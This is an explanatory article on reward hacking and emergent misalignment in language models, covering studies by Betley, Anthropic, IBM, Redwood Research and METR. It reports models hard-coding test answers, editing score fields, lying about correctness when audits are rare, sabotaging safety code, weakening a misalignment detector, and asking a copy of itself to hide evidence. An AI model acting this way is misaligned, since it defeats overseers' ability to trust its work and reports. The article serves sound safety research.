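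Cheating can spread through training even if it starts out rare. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem 1,000 times and gets a reward of 1 whenever its code passes the tests. In 990 attempts it tries to solve the problem and succeeds 5% of the time, and in the other 10 it copies the expected answers into its code and always passes. The average reward is 0.05 for an honest attempt, 1 for a cheating attempt, and about 0.06 over all attempts. Reinforcement learning usually compares each attempt's reward with the overall average, so it makes cheating more likely and honest attempts, as a group, slightly less likely, even though about 50 honest attempts pass and only 10 cheating ones do. If honest attempts succeeded 95% of the time, cheating would have hardly any advantage.

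The CoinRun agents never saw a training level where the coin was away from the end wall. But a language model that can cheat on its tests does encounter training problems where it can pass the tests without solving the problem, and the reward favours passing the tests. Adding more problems with equally weak tests would not help, because the reward itself is flawed.

Several studies suggest that when a model learns to cheat on coding tests, its behavior can also change in conversations unrelated to code.

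### Insecure code and hostile answers

Jan Betley and colleagues reported a change of this kind in early 2025 and called it *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts, none of which appeared in the examples. About 20% of its answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this rose to 65% when the wording of the questions evoked a coding task.

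Betley's group also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. This model stayed well behaved in the original tests, so the code's flaws alone could not explain the hostile answers. The researchers suggested that the hostile model had drawn on the apparent intention behind the code. A helpful assistant might write insecure code for a teacher, but one that slips it to an unsuspecting user is probably malicious, and a malicious assistant would give hostile answers to other questions too.

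Training examples need not be harmful to cause emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced some by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They speculate that the model still "perceives" ill intent in such answers. What the model learned earlier also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could use a model's internal activity on a question, recorded before the narrow training, to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

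The researchers wrote or chose the bad examples in these experiments. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, includes a case closer to ordinary training. A version of the o3-mini model learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning, and in a separate evaluation it sabotaged oversight more often than a comparison model did.

### Anthropic's study of cheating in production training

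In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what happens if a model learns to cheat in the kind of training that a developer really uses. They took a model trained only to predict text and taught it about some ways of cheating, through either extra documents or its instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding exercises from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One cheat was to write a program that ended early and reported success before the tests could find any errors.

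At about the point in training when the model learned to cheat, its results got worse on all of the researchers' tests for misalignment. Training had never rewarded any of the other misconduct. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, the model reasoned privately about hiding hostile aims behind a friendly answer. It also cooperated with imaginary criminals. When the researchers asked it to help with code for the safety study itself, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid being caught.

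The usual safety training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, removed only part of the misalignment. This training rewards a model according to ratings of its answers. It reduced misalignment to zero in tests that resembled ordinary conversation, but Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked through a task with software tools. The safety training had consisted of conversations, so it included few cases that could distinguish a model that behaved well everywhere from one that behaved well only in conversation.

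Three measures worked better: preventing the cheating (for example, by penalising it), making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last reduced misalignment by 75 to 90%, even though the model still cheated at almost every opportunity. Strictly forbidding cheating had the opposite effect, and a model that learned to cheat anyway behaved worse in other ways as well.

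The study is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers told the model about the cheats and chose exercises where the cheats would work. It is better evidence that cheating can lead to other misconduct, since the exercises were real and the reward came from passing tests.

### Four games with loopholes

A study that a team led by Pin-Yu Chen presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 looked at a narrower kind of spread, from one form of cheating to another. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four "vulnerability games", each with a deliberate loophole:

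- The model received harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles. It learned to behave safely when the style suggested a test, and unsafely when it suggested an ordinary user.
- The model answered questions and reported whether its own answers were correct. When audits were rare, it learned to claim that it was right every time.
- The model wrote summaries, and the reward measured how many words and phrases they shared with a reference text. Its summaries scored well but became less useful and coherent.
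- The model submitted code in a file that also contained a field for the score, and learned to change the score.

Simple arithmetic explains the second game. Suppose that claiming to be right earns 1 point if nobody checks, a false claim costs 4 points if an auditor finds it, and admitting an error earns nothing. If auditors check a fraction *q* of the answers, a false claim earns on average

(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 4 = 1 − 5*q*.

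Lying therefore earns more reward on average than honesty whenever auditors check fewer than a fifth of the answers. The reward values are invented, but any fixed penalty gives a similar threshold.

The models usually found these loopholes without being told to cheat. In the first two games they found the exploit by chance and repeated it after it was rewarded, while in the summary game cheating earned rewards from the start. According to IBM Research, a model that had learned one exploit could often use or discover others more easily, and a "student" model trained on a cheating model's output also cheated more. More capable models exploited loopholes more often, sometimes while getting better at the intended task, so the problem could go unnoticed as scores rose.

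IBM Research argues that these failures can occur even when the reward function is correct. That best describes the first game, where writing style served as a proxy, much as the hospital did for the X-ray networks. In the summary and file games, the reward itself was a poor measure of what the designers wanted. The four games are also mainly evidence that models learn to find more loopholes, which is different from becoming hostile in conversation.

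### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

When Anthropic told its model that cheating was acceptable, it was using a technique called *inoculation prompting*. A developer adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leaves it out when people use the model. Two groups developed the idea independently and described it in October 2025 in papers with the same main title.

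Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths questions whose answers were always in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both traits and used them on other topics. If every training example included the instruction to always speak Spanish, the model later answered in English when the instruction was absent, though still often in capitals. Asking for capitals during training had the reverse effect. The method also worked when half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without an added instruction, the model later used Spanish about 60% of the time, but when the researchers added an instruction to the Spanish half only, it reliably answered in French.

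The likely reason is that an instruction makes the behaviour less surprising. As in gradient starvation, an example changes a model less if the model already gives it a high probability, *p*. Suppose the model would start an answer in Spanish 1% of the time without an instruction and 90% of the time with one. The change is roughly proportional to 1 − *p*, which falls from 0.99 to 0.10, so the example changes the model about a tenth as much. This resembles the blocking that Kamin found in rats.

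Two experiments by Tan and colleagues support this explanation. In one, they tested an instruction that closely resembled a successful one but did not mention the bad behaviour, and this instruction failed to prevent emergent misalignment. In the other, they taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish. The same method was weaker with Alice, a character who used capitals, so a learned association does not always work as well as a direct request.

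For emergent misalignment, the researchers used a blunter instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It greatly reduced the hostile answers that models gave after training on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes. The models still showed the narrow behaviour they were trained on. For example, the model trained on insecure code still wrote it. Because the instruction already accounted for the apparent malice in the training examples, training was less likely to make malice part of the model's own character.

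Stopping the cheating itself requires a training instruction that asks for cheating. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen 2, entirely on solutions that passed one visible test by hard-coding the answer. They then checked the model's own solutions with two hidden tests. With two of the four inoculation instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, presumably because the examples had still taught it Python syntax and how to follow a request. Irrelevant instructions, such as one to avoid another programming language, did much worse.

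Wichers and colleagues also tried the method on an ordinary shortcut. They trained a model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance was positive, and every other review was neutral or negative. The test data reversed this pattern. Describing the pattern in an instruction during training recovered most of the accuracy that the model would otherwise have lost. Like retraining an image classifier's last layer, this requires the developer to know about the shortcut.

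Choosing a good instruction is partly trial and error. Instructions that drew more bad behaviour from a model before training tended to protect it better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings. In a fifth setting, no instruction drew out any cheating, so instructions could not be chosen this way. Small differences in wording also mattered. Telling a model to "behave" as if a user's answer was correct reduced its later flattery much more than telling it to "respond" as if the answer was correct. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that instructions often failed to draw out harmful behaviour, possibly because the models refused.

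### Bad behaviour that returns with a cue

A model trained with an instruction may learn to behave badly whenever it sees something similar. Tan and colleagues noticed that even the instruction "You write secure code" could bring back hostile answers in a model they had inoculated. Dubiński and colleagues call this problem conditional misalignment and studied it in inoculation and other common repairs. The table compares the share of misaligned answers with and without a cue from the training data.

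| Training | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, mixture with 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | almost 0 | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | almost 0 | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1, inoculated against a Hitler persona | 6% | 13% |

In the first two rows, the cue was as mild as a request to format the answer as Python code. Harmless examples mostly removed the bad behaviour from ordinary conversation, but mixing them into the training data left it nearly intact when the format resembled the insecure code. Further training on harmless chat reduced it much more, though not to zero. The third row qualifies Betley and colleagues' original result, because a legitimate reason for the code did not completely prevent the bad behaviour in GPT-4.1. GPT-4o showed almost none of it.

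The Hitler persona came from 90 examples whose answers matched facts about his life, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. After normal training on this mix, a model asked its name in the 90 examples' unusual format said "Hitler" 31% of the time. The researchers inoculated other copies by instructing them during training to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of these copies rarely or never gave the name without an instruction, but nearly always gave it when the training instruction was restored. Some also gave it when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. A differently worded inoculation suppressed the persona in every copy, and only very similar wording brought it back, so the danger depends heavily on the instruction.

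*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports much the same result using an invented word instead of an ordinary instruction. Every cue that contained the word increased misalignment, and cues that negated the instruction often did too. As with Hans's questioner, a cue can control the response without carrying the meaning people give it.

Differences in testing and training may explain why these results seem to conflict with Anthropic's success. Dubiński and colleagues point out that Anthropic's tests left out the training instruction, so they could not show what behavior it would bring back. Anthropic also used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, whereas in most of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments the model learned from answers written by another source. When GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, restoring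 the instruction made 21.6% of its answers to other questions misaligned if the examples came from another model, and 11.6% if they came from GPT-4.1 itself. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the examples included the reasoning behind each answer, although part of that fall occurred even when the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the markers around it. They did not test reinforcement learning itself.

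*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a further step to counter the leftover trigger. The researchers restore the inoculation instruction and train the model to answer as it does when the instruction is absent. They also test paraphrases of the instruction, since a fix that worked only on the exact wording would be of little use.

Inoculation also requires developers to know about the bad behaviour in advance. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave on request, and early experiments suggested that longer training might weaken the protection. Inoculation may still be worth using despite these drawbacks, because a model that misbehaves only after a rare cue is safer than one that does so everywhere. But good results on standard questions are then poor evidence that the bad behaviour is gone.

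### Four accounts of what the training instils

A model may cheat on tests for several reasons. The simplest explanation is that it learned a set of habits, such as hard-coding answers and agreeing with users, each of which earned rewards in its own setting. Gopher's habit of asking needless questions, which it learned from ten dialogues, would be one example. The model may also be pursuing reward itself, and cheat because it expects cheating to score well.

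A third account is that the model has inferred what kind of character it is from its own behaviour. Text on the internet associates cheating with dishonest people, so a model that learns to cheat may become more like such a person in other ways. The last account is that the model has some other long-term goal and strategically does whatever earns reward in training, which can include behaving well, so that developers will release it without changing that goal.

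In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a way to compare such accounts in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They treat a model's behaviour as the product of "cognitive patterns", which can be habits, aims or ways of reasoning, and ask which patterns would produce behaviour in training that preserves their influence after release. Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, names three groups that would do this very well. Fitness-seekers pursue reward, or influence over the released model, for its own sake. Schemers pursue that influence as a means to something else. Kludges are collections of narrower motives that together produce the rewarded behaviour. All three would cheat wherever cheating increased reward.

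As an invented example, suppose each round of training multiplies a pattern's influence by its success rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Habits start with 99% of the influence and succeed 95% of the time, while reward-seeking starts with 1% and always succeeds. After about 90 rounds, the two have equal influence. But if both always succeed, selection never changes their shares, and the result depends on the inductive bias that made habits more likely at the start.

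Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses what those starting tendencies might favour. Seeking reward and scheming are both simple in that a single goal applies in every situation. But a schemer also has to work out that earning reward serves its long-term goal, and check whether it still does. If this extra reasoning never changes what the model does in training, it may fade, leaving a model that seeks reward directly. The argument is plausible but untested, and it has little bearing on habits, which need no general goal.

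Even the pursuit of reward has several versions. A model might care about its reward for a whole task or only about the *return* that follows its current action,

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where *r* is the reward at each step and *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards. If the only reward comes at the end, both versions recommend the same actions, and training cannot distinguish them. They could differ after release, because a model that cares only about its current action has less reason to cooperate with its own later actions in a long plan.

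The character account complements the selection account by explaining where some of the starting tendencies come from. A model trained on text about cheats and villains has already learned a pattern that fits rewarded cheating. Alex Turner's claim that reward strengthens behaviour without necessarily becoming the goal fits habits or a character better than it fits reward-seeking. Mallen's follow-up adds that the selection model leaves out how an AI might revise its motives by reflecting on them, or pick up motives from other AIs after release. He thinks reflection might be the most important influence.

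### Evidence that could separate them

The best evidence for the character account is an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model permission to cheat. The model still cheated and earned the reward, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. If it had learned only coding habits, permission should have made little difference to that other misconduct, and those habits would not explain its hostile reasoning about its goals. A desire for reward explains some of the misconduct, since a model that wants to keep cheating has a motive to weaken a tool for detecting cheats, but it does not easily explain why permission reduced the misconduct so much.

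*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* supports this account with evidence from inside the network. It reports patterns of activity that correspond to a misaligned character and influence emergent misalignment. The results with cues complicate the account, because a model that is pleasant until someone asks for Python formatting does not have one stable character. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn different personas for different contexts.

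The accounts lead to different expectations about how a model will behave in situations that training did not cover. The table below is a rough guide, and a real model may combine several motives.

| What drives the model | A new kind of loophole | A believable offer to set its own reward | A casual question about its values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits | Probably misses it | No particular response | Ordinary answer |
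| Reward | Exploits it | Accepts | Whatever it expects to score well |
| A dishonest character | Exploits it if that suits the character | Depends on the character | May answer with hostility |
| A long-term strategy | Exploits it if that seems safe | Declines if accepting would prevent its release | Reassuring answer |

Interviews are a weak test because habits, reward-seeking and strategy could all produce a pleasant answer, as the last column shows. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* similarly argues that training may improve a model's results on alignment tests without changing its motives.

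Redwood Research calls the offer in the third column an honest test. Researchers would give a model real control over its own training inside an isolated system and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A model that cared only about its present reward should accept. The test depends on the model believing the offer. If developers later penalise models that accept, future models may learn to distrust such offers, and the test would stop working.

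Developers can also keep a reliable but expensive check out of training and use it only to look for cheating, much as Wichers and colleagues used hidden tests. This can reveal that a model cheats, but not why, because a schemer may need to cheat in training as much as a reward-seeker does. A better experiment would change one thing at a time, for example by leaving the loophole in place but no longer rewarding its use. A model that cheats out of habit should continue for a while, whereas one that wanted reward and understood the change should stop at once.

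Why a model cheats affects what it might do later. A model with a few coding habits would probably not invent a new way to seize control of its reward, but a more capable model that wanted reward might.

### A score that depends on how the model succeeded

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that this is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it from more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

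METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In some attempts the model exploited the test environment to learn about hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

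| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

Suppose that a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. The same ten attempts give different estimates of its horizon, depending on how evaluators count the cheating. If the cheating attempts count as failures, the success rate is 30% and the horizon is probably below 16 hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 16 hours. If they are excluded, the model has three successes in six attempts, which puts the horizon at about 16 hours.

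None of the three methods shows what the model could have done without cheating. Scoring a cheat as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have managed the full task if it hadn't taken a shortcut. Scoring it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the resulting interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals. It also warned that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

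OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it cautions the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. OpenAI had avoided training the model on its written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions in that reasoning. But the incidents OpenAI shared included the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. If a future model showed far less misconduct, METR could become more concerned, since the model might have learned to avoid detection.
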